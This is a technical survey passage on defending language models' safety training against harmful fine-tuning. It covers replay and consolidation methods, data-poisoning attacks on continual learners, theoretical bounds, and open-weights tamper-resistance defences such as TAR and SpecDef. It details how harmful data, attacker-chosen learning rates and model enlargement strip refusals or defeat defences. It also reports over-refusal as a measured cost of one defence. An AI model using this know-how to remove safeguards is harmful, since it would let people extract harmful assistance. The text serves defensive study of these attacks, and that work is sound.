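Learning without Forgetting seems to collapse suddenly between 10% and 20% harmful data. In the main results, however, its attack success rates with and without harmful data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). Separate training runs would rarely agree so exactly, and someone may have copied one set of numbers into the wrong table. If the 10% figures are wrong, the collapse could begin earlier, but the method still fails at 20%.

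The result for Dark Experience Replay is the best evidence against the claim that methods designed for benign tasks fail on hostile data. The attack clearly worked, since plain fine-tuning on the same data left a model that answered 84.8% of harmful requests. With 250 stored refusals against 1,500 harmful examples, Dark Experience Replay kept the rate to 4.8%, and the model scored 20.6% on maths, compared with 21.4% after plain fine-tuning. It also worked on the other two models when they were fine-tuned on maths data, presumably with the default 10% of harmful examples. The rate was 7.1% for Mistral and 4.0% for Gemma, against 83.7% and 78.8% with plain fine-tuning. Lisa did better on Gemma (0.6%) but worse on Mistral (19.5%), and it reduced Gemma's maths score by about a third.

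The drawback of Dark Experience Replay was over-refusal. With 10% harmful data, models trained with it refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that sound harmful, depending on the task. Models trained with plain fine-tuning refused about 1%, though mostly because they complied with nearly everything. Alssum and colleagues don't give a figure for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the over-refusal may come from the original safety training. They also didn't measure over-refusal with 30% harmful data, where the method's safety result is most impressive.

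### What the best result leaves open

The experiments used examples from the same public dataset against every defence, and none were chosen to beat Dark Experience Replay. An adaptive adversary would look for requests unlike anything in the buffer, or for harmless-looking data of the kind that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A provider can't infer from the 4.8% figure how well the defence would hold up against such data. The figure is also an average over three sets of requests, so one category of harm could be much less protected than the rest.

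Alssum and colleagues' training was fairly short, at three passes, and they used only one learning rate setting. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses customer data that are half harmful and trains for 20 passes, to avoid comparing defences with "under-trained baselines". Its learning rate is a fifth of Alssum and colleagues' peak rate, so the number of passes alone overstates the difference. Even so, three passes at one learning rate setting can't show whether Dark Experience Replay prevents the loss of refusals or only delays it.

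The result doesn't apply to open weights, because an attacker can leave out the replay term. The relevant figure there is the 84.8% for plain fine-tuning.

Alssum and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The gap between 84.8% and 4.8% is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 3.5% to 4.8% could be. They also didn't test elastic weight consolidation on harmful data, because it had already done poorly on benign data. Its behaviour under attack is better documented in image classifiers.

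### Data built to cause forgetting

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested two consolidation methods on five shuffled-pixel digit tasks, the kind of sequence on which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had demonstrated elastic weight consolidation. The attacker made small changes to the images of the fifth task to make the network forget one chosen earlier task. The attacker was strong, with access to the data from all the earlier tasks, a copy of the network, and knowledge of the protective method.

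| Training on the fifth task | Accuracy on the first task |
|---|---|
| Plain training, clean data | 80.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, clean data | 90.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, random noise | 86.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, optimised data | 60.1% |
| Synaptic intelligence, clean data | 91.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence, random noise | 91.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence, optimised data | 51.9% |

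Synaptic intelligence is another consolidation method. With either method, the attacked network remembered less of the first task than an unprotected network did after clean data. Yet it classified about 96% of the fifth task's test images correctly, so a trainer who checked only that task would not have noticed the damage. Random noise did little damage, so the harm came from aiming the changes. However, Han and colleagues didn't attack the unprotected network, so we can't tell how much the penalties reduced the damage. Their results on a second sequence, where each task has different digits, are hard to interpret because elastic weight consolidation got only 43.2% on the first task even with clean data.

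Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, needed far less poisoned data, between 1% and 5% of the last two of five tasks. They compared data that openly contradict the first task with a subtler kind that carries correct labels for the new task. These are the accuracies on the first task for rotated digits, with 5% poison and, for the subtle kind, an attacker who knew the model's parameters:

| Method | Clean data | Subtle poison | Open contradiction |
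|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 63.2% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 64.8% | 52.3% | 32.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 54.5% | 42.4% | 21.4% |
| Deep generative replay | 93.3% | 83.4% | 16.5% |

Openly contradictory data did much more damage than subtle poison, as the linear theory would suggest. When the attacker knew nothing about the model, the subtle poison lowered the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation only to 59.6%, and the margin of error overlaps with that of the clean result. Deep generative replay, which trains a second network to produce imitations of old examples, started with the highest accuracy and ended with the lowest. On a sequence of two-digit tasks, the contradictory data reduced its accuracy from 87.1% to 4.3%, which is worse than guessing.

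A filter might catch the more damaging data. Liu and Ditzler tested a simple outlier filter on images of zeros and ones, and it detected 98.5% of the contradictory examples and 7.8% of the subtle ones. On photographs, the same filter detected only 10.3% of the contradictory examples when it used raw pixels and 57.6% when it used a network's internal features. A provider therefore can't assume that contradictory examples are easy to detect in more complex data.

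*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest test of consolidation in this period. It tests an attack on five methods that penalise changes to important parameters, using three collections of photographs. The attacker had the network's parameters and the new task's data but none of the old data, and didn't know which method the trainer used. With elastic weight consolidation, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 5.2 to 29.1 points on CIFAR-100, from 3.9 to 34.4 on miniImageNet and from 0.4 to 25.9 on tinyImageNet. Random noise within the same limits caused losses of 12.2, 14.6 and 7.3 points.

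Some of that damage didn't depend on carefully targeted data. For one of the other methods, Riemannian Walk, random noise on CIFAR-100 caused more forgetting than the optimised data (25.5 points against 21.6). The attack was also easier to notice than the one by Han and colleagues, because it reduced accuracy on the new task. With elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, that accuracy fell from 68.3% to 25.5%, or to 42.2% when the attacker tried to preserve it.

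Abbasi and colleagues also tested two remedies. Raising the penalty strength in elastic weight consolidation weakened the attack only slightly and seriously harmed the network's overall performance. Keeping the old data secret didn't help, because the attacker caused about 28 points of forgetting with or without the data. A provider therefore can't rely on hiding its safety data when the attacker has the model, although customers of a hosted service usually don't have it.

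### Later work on images

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, asked how much harm a much weaker attacker could do. Theirs could corrupt a single task, had no access to the network or to other tasks, and didn't optimise the data, which places the study in the middle of the ladder. Using Learning without Forgetting on ten classes of photographs, the network's final accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 62.3% to 43.8% in the more damaging of two attacks. Accuracy on later tasks also fell, from 63.9% to 50.2%. (*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes all the attacks in the existing literature as aiming at forgetting, which overlooks this second effect.)

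One attack lowered the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation on earlier tasks from 11.6% on clean data to 3.7%, and the other raised it to 15.0%. The clean-data accuracy was so low that the method had hardly protected those tasks even without an attack.

A store of 2,000 clean examples removed almost all the damage to earlier tasks, even in a network with no other protection. This fits the good results for Dark Experience Replay. Pawlak and colleagues consider a clean store unrealistic, since an attacker might poison several tasks and so reach the stored examples. But it is quite realistic for refusals, because the provider writes those examples before any customer arrives.

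Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, supply a theorem about consolidation. They prove that no penalty on changes to the parameters can guarantee convergence to the right answer if an attacker consistently shifts the data in a fixed share of all tasks. Their proof uses a model with one parameter w, whose correct value is w*. The attacker adds Δ to the answer in every task. If c_t is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the strength of the penalty, the average error after task t is

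m_t = c_t m_{t−1} + (1 − c_t) Δ

A weak penalty lets the error approach Δ, as the attacker wants. If the penalty is strong enough to prevent this, part of the model's initial error never goes away.

That theorem is less discouraging for safety training than it sounds. A model that already refuses has almost no initial error on refusals, so setting c_t to 1, which freezes the model, would protect them perfectly. Hu and Duan count this as a failure because their learner starts out untrained. But freezing doesn't work for the provider, because a frozen model can't learn the customer's task either.

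Hu and Duan split photographs into 100 tasks and compared elastic weight consolidation with iCaRL, a rehearsal method. When the attacker poisoned ten tasks at random, iCaRL did better, which they attribute to its clean stored examples. When the attacker poisoned tasks frequently and tailored the data to each method, iCaRL did significantly worse. They say this is because it has no penalty to limit its sensitivity to the attack. Poisoned examples may also have entered its store, which couldn't happen if the store held only a provider's own refusals. Still, the methods' ranking reversed when the attack changed, so a ranking from one kind of attack may not hold for another.

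### A checklist for reading a study

Someone who has to judge a defence from a published experiment can ask the following questions.

- Who chose the data, and what were they trying to achieve? Random tasks and public harmful datasets test typical cases. The study should also run the same attack on an undefended model, as Alssum and colleagues did. Otherwise a low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was weak, and a high one doesn't show that the defence was useless.
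- Did the person choosing the data know the defence? The attacker in the study by Han and colleagues did, while the one in *BrainWash* knew the network but not the method. If a defence relies on a secret, such as the contents of a buffer, the study should say what happens when the attacker learns it.
- Did the experimenters vary the learning rate and the length of training? *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on safety training, searches learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 for most of its attacks, and a defence tested at one value might fail at another.
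- Did they report the worst run? Averages over repeated runs, test sets or types of harm can hide a complete failure in one of them. The end of training isn't always the worst point either. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, a defended model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as its general capability declined.
- What did the defence cost? A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the study needs to report the score on the customer's task and the refusal rate on harmless requests, measured at the same level of attack as the safety result.

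## Sorting the guarantees that survive hostile data from those that do not

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover every dataset an attacker might use, provided its assumptions don't exclude hostile data. Most upper bounds on forgetting do exclude it, by assuming that old tasks return, that tasks come in random order or that one model can solve every task. Lower bounds still hold for hostile data. A few upper bounds do too, but only while the defender runs the training, and for a language model they are mostly too weak to be useful.

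### Why lower bounds carry over

An upper bound on forgetting covers every dataset in some permitted collection, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who brings a dataset from outside. A lower bound establishes that some dataset in the collection causes at least a certain amount of forgetting, so it still holds when the collection is enlarged. For example, Evron and colleagues caused almost total forgetting with a sequence of tasks that all share a solution. Dropping this requirement, called joint realizability, gives the attacker more options and leaves that sequence available.

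Lower bounds that rely on a random task also hold against hostile data, because an attacker who chooses the task can do at least as much damage as a random choice would. One example is the memory bound by Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, where the last task contradicts a randomly chosen block of earlier examples.

The lower bounds also have conditions. The bound by Evron and colleagues covers only plain training of a linear model, and the memory bound does not limit a provider who stores the safety data.

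The upper bounds on forgetting assume that the old task recurs and that the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning one model can fit them all. A provider can make the old task recur by replaying the safety data, but can't guarantee joint realizability, because the customer writes the answers in the fine-tuning data and can make them contradict the safety data.

### A penalty that works for any customer data

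*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves four theorems about fine-tuning with a safeguard. Two concern a penalty on the safety loss, and two concern a limit on how far the parameters may move.

With the penalty, the provider minimises

L_user(θ) + λ L_safe(θ)

Here L_safe is the average loss on proxy safety data, which stand in for the original safety data if the developer hasn't released them. This is plain rehearsal with a separate average for each dataset. At the minimum, the total can't be higher than it was for the safe model, so

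L_user(θ) + λ L_safe(θ) ≤ L_user(θ_safe) + λ L_safe(θ_safe)

L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ_safe) ≤ (L_user(θ_safe) − L_user(θ)) / λ

If no log-probability exceeds C in absolute value, the two customer losses differ by at most 2C, so the excess loss on the proxy data is at most 2C/λ. This bound holds for any customer data, even data that contradicts every refusal the provider has stored.

As λ grows, the bound falls at the same rate as the excess loss in the earlier case where every customer example contradicts the buffer. In that case the model refuses with probability λ/(1 + λ), and its excess loss is close to 1/λ when λ is large.

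The penalty also has a cost. Chen, Shen and colleagues prove that the customer's loss ends up above its best possible value by at most

λ Σ D(x) · KL(x)

The sum runs over requests x that appear in both datasets. D(x) is x's share of the proxy data, and KL(x) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two datasets' answers to x differ. If the datasets have no requests in common, the penalty doesn't worsen the customer's fine-tuning result, however large λ is. If a hostile customer supplies harmful answers to the provider's own proxy requests, the limit on how much the penalty can worsen that result becomes very high, which suits the provider because it doesn't want the model to learn those answers.

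The proof of this second result assumes a form of joint realizability, meaning that a single model can give the customer's answers to the customer's requests and the provider's answers to all others, however similar the requests are. The bound on the safety loss doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares the trained model with a safe one.

### How large the penalty has to be

Chen, Shen and colleagues write their assumption about C as log P ≤ C. Every language model satisfies this with C = 0, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that the smallest penalty prevents any loss of safety. The proof requires a limit on the absolute value, |log P| ≤ C, which means that the model never assigns any reply a probability below e^−C.

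For long replies, C is large. Suppose that a reply has 100 tokens and that the model gives each token a probability of at least 0.00001. The least likely reply then has a probability of 10^−500, and C is about 1,151. To keep the excess loss below 0.1 nats, the provider needs a λ of about 23,000. (If the safe model's answers to the proxy requests are all refusals, an excess of 0.1 nats means that the trained model still refuses at least 90% of them on average.)

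The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary because the loss on text can't be negative. Without that factor, a λ of about 11,500 is enough. But the floor of 0.00001 is optimistic. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guaranteeing each one that probability would use up 32% of the total at every position.

A λ of this size could hurt honest customers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the proxy requests also appears in an honest customer's data, and the customer's preferred answers differ from the provider's by 1 nat. With λ at 23,000, the theorem allows the customer's loss to be 23 nats above its best value.

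A provider can do better without using C. The derivation shows that the excess safety loss is at most L_user(θ_safe)/λ, and the provider can compute L_user(θ_safe) before training by running the safe model on the customer's data. If L_user(θ_safe) is 150 nats per reply, a λ of 1,500 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. A hostile customer can raise L_user(θ_safe) by supplying answers that are very unlikely under the safe model, but the provider will see the higher value and can increase λ or turn the job down.

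The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. But the argument for safety works whenever the total loss is no higher after training than before, and a provider can check that. A provider who has the proxy data can also measure the safety loss directly after training, so the theorem is mainly useful for choosing λ in advance.

Raising λ can't make up for requests missing from the proxy data, as with the bound that Fang and colleagues cite. The full theorem adds terms for the mismatch with the original safety data, and the proof multiplies most of them by C. With C at 1,151, omitting a kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original data adds about 4.6 nats to the bound, which a model that refuses only 1% of requests could then satisfy.

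Chen, Shen and colleagues tested whether the theorems predict the right trends but did not test the bounds under attack. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions that they treated as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on other ordinary datasets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. Even at λ = 0.9, with C at 1,151, the bound of 2C/λ is about 2,560 nats, more than the largest loss that C allows.

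The trends did match the theory. Orca's answers come from GPT-4, and proxy data preserved performance on Orca better when its answers also came from GPT-4 than when an older model answered the same requests. The penalty impaired learning least on code, which has little overlap with Orca.

### A limit on distance

The other safeguard is a drift budget on the parameters, here a hard limit, ‖θ − θ_safe‖ ≤ ε. The provider needs no safety data to enforce it. Let L be the steepest average slope of the safety loss between θ_safe and any other point within the limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues' third theorem is then

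L_safe(θ) − L_safe(θ_safe) ≤ Lε

This also holds for any customer data. It holds even if training stops early or goes badly, because it covers every point within the limit.

L must hold across the whole ball of permitted parameter settings, including those the model hasn't reached yet. In the logistic example, the slope of the safety loss is only 0.001 at the start, where θ is 6.9. With ε = 6.9, θ can fall to zero, which raises the loss by 0.69, so L has to be at least 0.1, or 100 times the initial slope. A provider who used the initial slope as L would expect the loss to rise by at most 0.007.

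The fourth theorem guarantees that performance on the customer's task still improves. If g is the gradient of the customer's loss at θ_safe and L′ is an upper bound on that loss's curvature, the loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′). As printed, this bound applies even when ε is zero and the parameters can't move. But the proof uses a step of length ‖g‖/L′, so ε must be at least that large. For a smaller ε, the same reasoning shows that the loss falls by at least ε‖g‖/2.

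A tighter limit therefore permits less damage but also guarantees less learning. In their experiments, Chen, Shen and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the squared distance. This kept the loss on Orca low, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with a penalty on the safety loss.

For open weights, nobody enforces ε, but the same inequality means that raising the safety loss by Δ requires moving the parameters by at least Δ/L, provided L holds throughout the region they move through. Moving them a long way doesn't necessarily take much compute, since a higher learning rate can cover the distance in fewer steps.

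### Why random directions don't reveal L

A provider might try to estimate L by moving the parameters in random directions and measuring how much safety suffers. The estimate would be far too low. Suppose that a model has a billion parameters and that its safety loss curves in only ten directions, with the same curvature c in each. A step of length η along one of those directions raises the loss by ½cη². For a step in a random direction, the average rise is

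(η²/2) · Tr(F)/n

This formula comes from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the February version of the work by Turbal and colleagues. Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, here 10c, and n is the number of parameters. The average curvature is therefore c divided by 100 million, and the curvature in the worst direction is 100 million times the average.

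Sampling more random directions doesn't help, because the chance that one does even 1% as much damage as the worst direction is less than 1 in 10^2,000,000.

Because the damage grows with the square of the distance, a provider who set ε from the average over directions would make it 10,000 times too large. Setting ε from the worst direction would be safe, but it would confine an honest customer's model to a ball 10,000 times narrower, even though nearly every direction is harmless.

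Springer and colleagues use the random update to model what should happen if fine-tuning had no particular direction, then argue that real fine-tuning doesn't behave this way. Among other evidence, they cite a finding that removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open models in random directions. They found that refusals held up near the original weights, then collapsed abruptly farther away. They call the safe region a "safety basin". Their VISAGE score averages a model's safety over random moves of up to half the size of each layer's weights.

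| Model | VISAGE score | Attack success before fine-tuning | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

The score ranked the two models correctly, but ten examples were enough to break even the better one. Peng and colleagues found that averaging over just three random directions gave a stable score, as one would expect if almost every random direction misses the few dangerous ones. They didn't use random directions to plot the path that fine-tuning had taken, because these are nearly at right angles to it.

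The same problem affects defences that define safety through such a basin. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin as a region of a plane spanned by two random directions. When fine-tuning changes a model with billions of parameters, almost all of the change lies outside any such plane, so the size of that region doesn't limit what hostile data can do.

Searching for the most damaging direction, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did, gives a much more realistic estimate of L. But the distance theorem needs an upper bound on L, and a search gives only a lower bound, because a better search might find a worse direction.

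### A distance limit with a known constant

Chen, Wei and colleagues also prove a bound in which the constant is known. The provider adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter before the model answers. Averaging over the noise smooths out sudden changes, so the average safety score can change by at most 1/(√(2π)σ) per unit of distance, however abruptly the model behaves without noise. This technique is called randomized smoothing, and it comes from research on images altered to fool classifiers. A sharper version of the bound is

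new score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − distance/σ)

where the score is the expected share of harmful requests that the noisy model handles safely, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The bound holds for both benign and hostile data. Chen, Wei and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5-7B with σ at 0.003. At that noise level the average safety score is at least 0.9, but the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the parameters by 0.0038. By comparison, the noise itself moves the model's 7 billion parameters by a total distance of about 250. A single step with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves them by about 0.8 if it updates every weight, which is more than 200 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to 0.5.

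The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ, so covering that one step would take a σ of about 0.65. That is far more noise than the model can withstand, since its coding score had already fallen from 0.88 to zero at a noise level of 0.006 in a random direction.

Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose and suggest training models to withstand more noise. When they trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters this way, it lost less of its earlier performance after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Such training may help honest customers, but the experiment didn't include hostile data.

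The paper also argues that random noise should do at least as much harm as benign fine-tuning, because benign fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. It defines "benign" data as data similar to the model's original training data. But many honest customers fine-tune on other data, such as Alpaca, which did damage sooner than random noise in the paper's own tests.

### Low regret doesn't mean low forgetting

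Online learning, the theory of making a sequence of decisions while the problem changes, has guarantees that explicitly allow an adversary. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013), a learner picks a point x_t at each step and pays a cost f_t(x_t). An adversary chooses the cost functions and may react to everything the learner has done. The only restriction is a variation budget V on the total change:

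Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V

The learner's regret is its total cost minus the cost of making the best choice at every step:

Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ min_x f_t(x)

Besbes and colleagues prove that average regret can go to zero over a long sequence if V grows more slowly than the number of steps T, and that no learner can achieve this if V grows in proportion to T. When the learner sees noisy gradients and the costs are strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the best achievable regret is of order √(VT).

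Such a guarantee holds against an adversary, but it measures the wrong thing for safety training. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, x lies between −1 and 2, and the cost is x² for the first half of the steps and x² − 2x for the second half. The best choice therefore moves from 0 to 1. The change in cost uses 4 units of the variation budget, no matter how long the sequence is. With 10,000 steps, the best achievable regret is of order 200, or about 0.02 per step.

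If the old cost is the safety loss and the new one is a hostile customer's loss, a learner with low regret moves quickly from 0 to 1, which raises its safety loss from 0 to 1. It scores well because it soon does what the customer wants. Staying at 0 would preserve the refusals perfectly but add 1 unit of regret at every step after the change.

Comparing the learner with the best fixed choice doesn't solve the problem. That choice is ½, a compromise whose loss is ¼ higher than necessary at every step, so a learner that switches completely to the new task does better than the best fixed choice.

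To achieve low regret, Besbes and colleagues even make the learner forget deliberately. Their method divides the sequence into blocks and restarts the learner at the start of each, so that old observations can't slow its adaptation. Shorter blocks let the learner adapt faster, but longer ones average out more noise. In the example with 10,000 steps, the best block length is on the order of 50.

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) refines the budget so that a change counts for less if it is brief or affects only a small part of the functions' domain. This is more realistic for many applications, but it could make matters worse for safety, because an attacker needs to change the loss only around the safe model, and such a change would use up little of the budget.

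Evron and colleagues' sequence of many small turns produces low regret but almost total forgetting. They also point out that if all the tasks are at right angles to one another, the model forgets nothing but has large regret, because no task prepares it for the next. A provider who needs refusals to survive has to measure the loss on the safety data after training, because low regret on the customer's data doesn't rule out forgetting.

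### Results, assumptions and who runs the training

In this table, the hosted case is a hostile customer whose provider runs the training.

| Result | Assumption | Hosted case | Open-weights case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen task order can cause almost total forgetting | Linear model, plain training | Holds if the provider adds no protection | Holds |
| Some task sequences require a minimum amount of memory | One pass through the tasks, certain families of rules | Holds, but the provider can store enough | Holds, but the attacker has no reason to preserve refusals |
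| Forgetting fades when tasks repeat in a cycle | Linear model, joint realizability | Fails if the data contradict the refusals | Fails |
| Forgetting fades in a random order | Linear model, joint realizability, nobody chooses the order | Fails | Fails |
| A safety penalty keeps the excess loss below 2C/λ | Limit on log-probabilities, total loss no higher than at the start | Holds on the proxy data, but λ may have to be in the thousands | Fails, because the attacker leaves out the penalty |
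| A distance limit keeps the rise in safety loss below Lε | L covers the worst direction in the whole ball | Holds for any data, but L is unknown | Gives only a minimum distance that the attacker must move |
| Noise in the parameters limits the fall in the safety score | The provider adds noise whenever the model answers | Holds, but only for very short distances | Fails, because the attacker leaves out the noise |
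| Gradient projection memory preserves old outputs exactly | Old inputs lie within the stored directions, and all other parameters stay frozen | Holds for those inputs | Fails, because the attacker leaves out the projection |
| Average regret goes to zero | The variation budget grows more slowly than the number of steps | May hold, but doesn't limit forgetting | May hold, but doesn't limit forgetting |

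## Measuring resistance in the attacker's compute, data and training steps

With open weights, the defender can only choose the parameters from which harmful training starts. A well-chosen starting point gives the model resistance, meaning that an attacker needs more compute, data or training steps to remove the protected behaviour.

### Why a guarantee for open weights names a price

An attacker with enough compute can overwrite the released parameters with random numbers and train the same network from scratch on any data. No choice of released parameters prevents this, so no defence for open weights can guarantee resistance to an attacker with unlimited resources. It can only guarantee resistance up to some amount of compute, data and training steps, which can't exceed what pretraining requires. The limit is lower still if someone else has released a similarly capable model without the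 defence, because the attacker can use that model instead.

Researchers assume that the attacker's compute is limited. Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who won't use a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers with enough resources to train a language model from scratch, and suggests leaving them to compute governance.

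Their paper sets out conditions that a defence should meet before anyone calls a model "immunized". The main one is resistance. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, h, and the highest value they will accept, φ. If θ_t stands for the parameters after t steps of harmful training, the two versions are:

strong resistance: h(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: h(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t below T

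Weak resistance means that a model withstands an attack of up to T training steps. Strong resistance means that it withstands any number of steps, which is why a model with open weights can't have it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests using cryptography to prevent anyone from changing the weights without authorisation, but the weights are then no longer fully open.

The paper also sets conditions on how useful the defended model remains and how widely its resistance applies. Stability requires the model to perform about as well as before on harmless tasks. Generalization requires resistance to harmful data that the defender didn't have, ideally including other kinds of harm. An optional condition, trainability, is that the model can learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended one. Without trainability, people with no bad intentions would have a reason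 to remove the defence.

### Steps mean little without the learning rate

A claim that an attacker needs some minimum number of training steps has to hold at every learning rate, because the attacker chooses the rate. Rosati and colleagues tested this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They took models that other researchers had already trained to suppress this knowledge and trained each one on 1,020 of the questions, six at a time, for up to 510 steps. They counted the knowledge as relearned once the model answered more than 60% of the remaining 255 questions correctly.

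The table gives the average number of steps this took. TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated attacks. RepNoise trains a model so that harmful text produces something like random noise in its internal state.

| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
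| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model seemed almost fully resistant, with its accuracy rising only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, its resistance failed after about 66 steps.

The run at the lowest learning rate may have been too short. Rosati and colleagues used an Adam-type optimizer, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so steps times learning rate roughly indicates how far a parameter can move. The TAR model's resistance failed when this product was 0.00063 at a learning rate of 0.000005 and 0.00066 at 0.00001. At the lowest rate, the full 510 steps give only 0.00051, and the true figure is smaller because the learning rate declined during the run. The model had therefore probably moved less than it had when its resistance failed in the other runs.

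Comparing a defended model with an undefended one at the same learning rate gives a steadier measure. At the three higher rates, TAR made relearning take about three to seven times as long, but an attacker who tries a few learning rates would still need only 66 steps.

Refusals show the same pattern. When Rosati and colleagues trained a RepNoise model on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, under 10% of its replies were harmful after 2,597 steps. At the highest learning rate, the harmful share passed 60% after about 63 steps, compared with 40 steps for an undefended Llama model.

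Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to some learning rates that weren't used in its training. Across their attacks, the TAR model's accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. The refusal version of TAR gave much less protection. After five fine-tuning attacks, it answered 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across three hazardous subjects, so it does poorly on stability.

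The number of examples in each step matters too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest attacks in earlier studies of hazardous biology knowledge. One study ran 3,000 steps with one example in each, for a total of 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues ran only 500 steps, but with up to 128 examples in each, for a total of up to 64,000.

### How curvature sets the number of steps

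A defender can try to make each step less effective by changing the curvature of the loss. Suppose the attacker's loss depends on two parameters:

½(c x² + a y²)

Each training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc and y by 1 − ηa. If η is above 2/c, x overshoots zero by more at every step and training fails. The steepest curvature, c, therefore limits the learning rate for both parameters. With η = 1/c, each step shrinks y by only a fraction a/c.

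The ratio c/a is called the condition number. Reducing y by 90% takes about 22 steps when the condition number is 10 and about 2,300 when it is 1,000. A defender can therefore slow down learning in all other directions by making the loss much steeper in one.

Rosati and colleagues chose to delay an attacker through the curvature of the loss after rejecting two other options. A defender could start the model in a bad local minimum, where gradient descent gets stuck, but such minima are rare in deep networks and adding noise to training can get a model out. A defender could also start the model far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to the solutions of most tasks.

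The SpecDef defence uses the fact that very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a model's output is u·v·x, where x is the input. Multiplying u by 1,000 and dividing v by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged, but the curvature of a squared-error loss with respect to v is proportional to u², so it rises a millionfold. In a language model, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and compensates elsewhere to keep the outputs the same. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it can stretch its input. Stable training then requires a learning rate so small that updates to the rest of the model have almost no effect.

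With a multiplier of 10,000, every run of the WMDP-Bio attack collapsed at every learning rate tested. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had doubled by the first check at step 10, and accuracy was no better than guessing. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because an attacker wants a working model. Their table lists these runs as "10" steps, the same number an undefended model needed to relearn the material at the highest learning rate, so step counts should be reported with the reason each run ended. Protecting refusals against harmful fine-tuning took a larger multiplier, since some runs didn't collapse at 10,000 but all did at a million.

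SpecDef meets the stability condition well because even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on standard tests by at most about one point. It obstructs harmless training as much as harmful training, so it fails the trainability condition completely. A publisher who wants people to adapt the model couldn't use it in this form.

### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues calculate how much an informed attacker must enlarge the model to undo SpecDef. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. They also show that, under mild assumptions about the network, large weight matrices are the only source of unlimited curvature, so the result applies to every method that slows training by reshaping the curvature without changing the outputs.

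The model size the attacker needs grows much more slowly than the largest singular value the defender sets. If harmful training works normally once that value is down to 100, a value of a million forces the attacker to triple the size of the model. Raising it to a trillion takes the defender almost no effort, but it only doubles the attacker's model again, to six times its original size. The defender would reach the limits of numerical precision long before the attacker ran out of memory.

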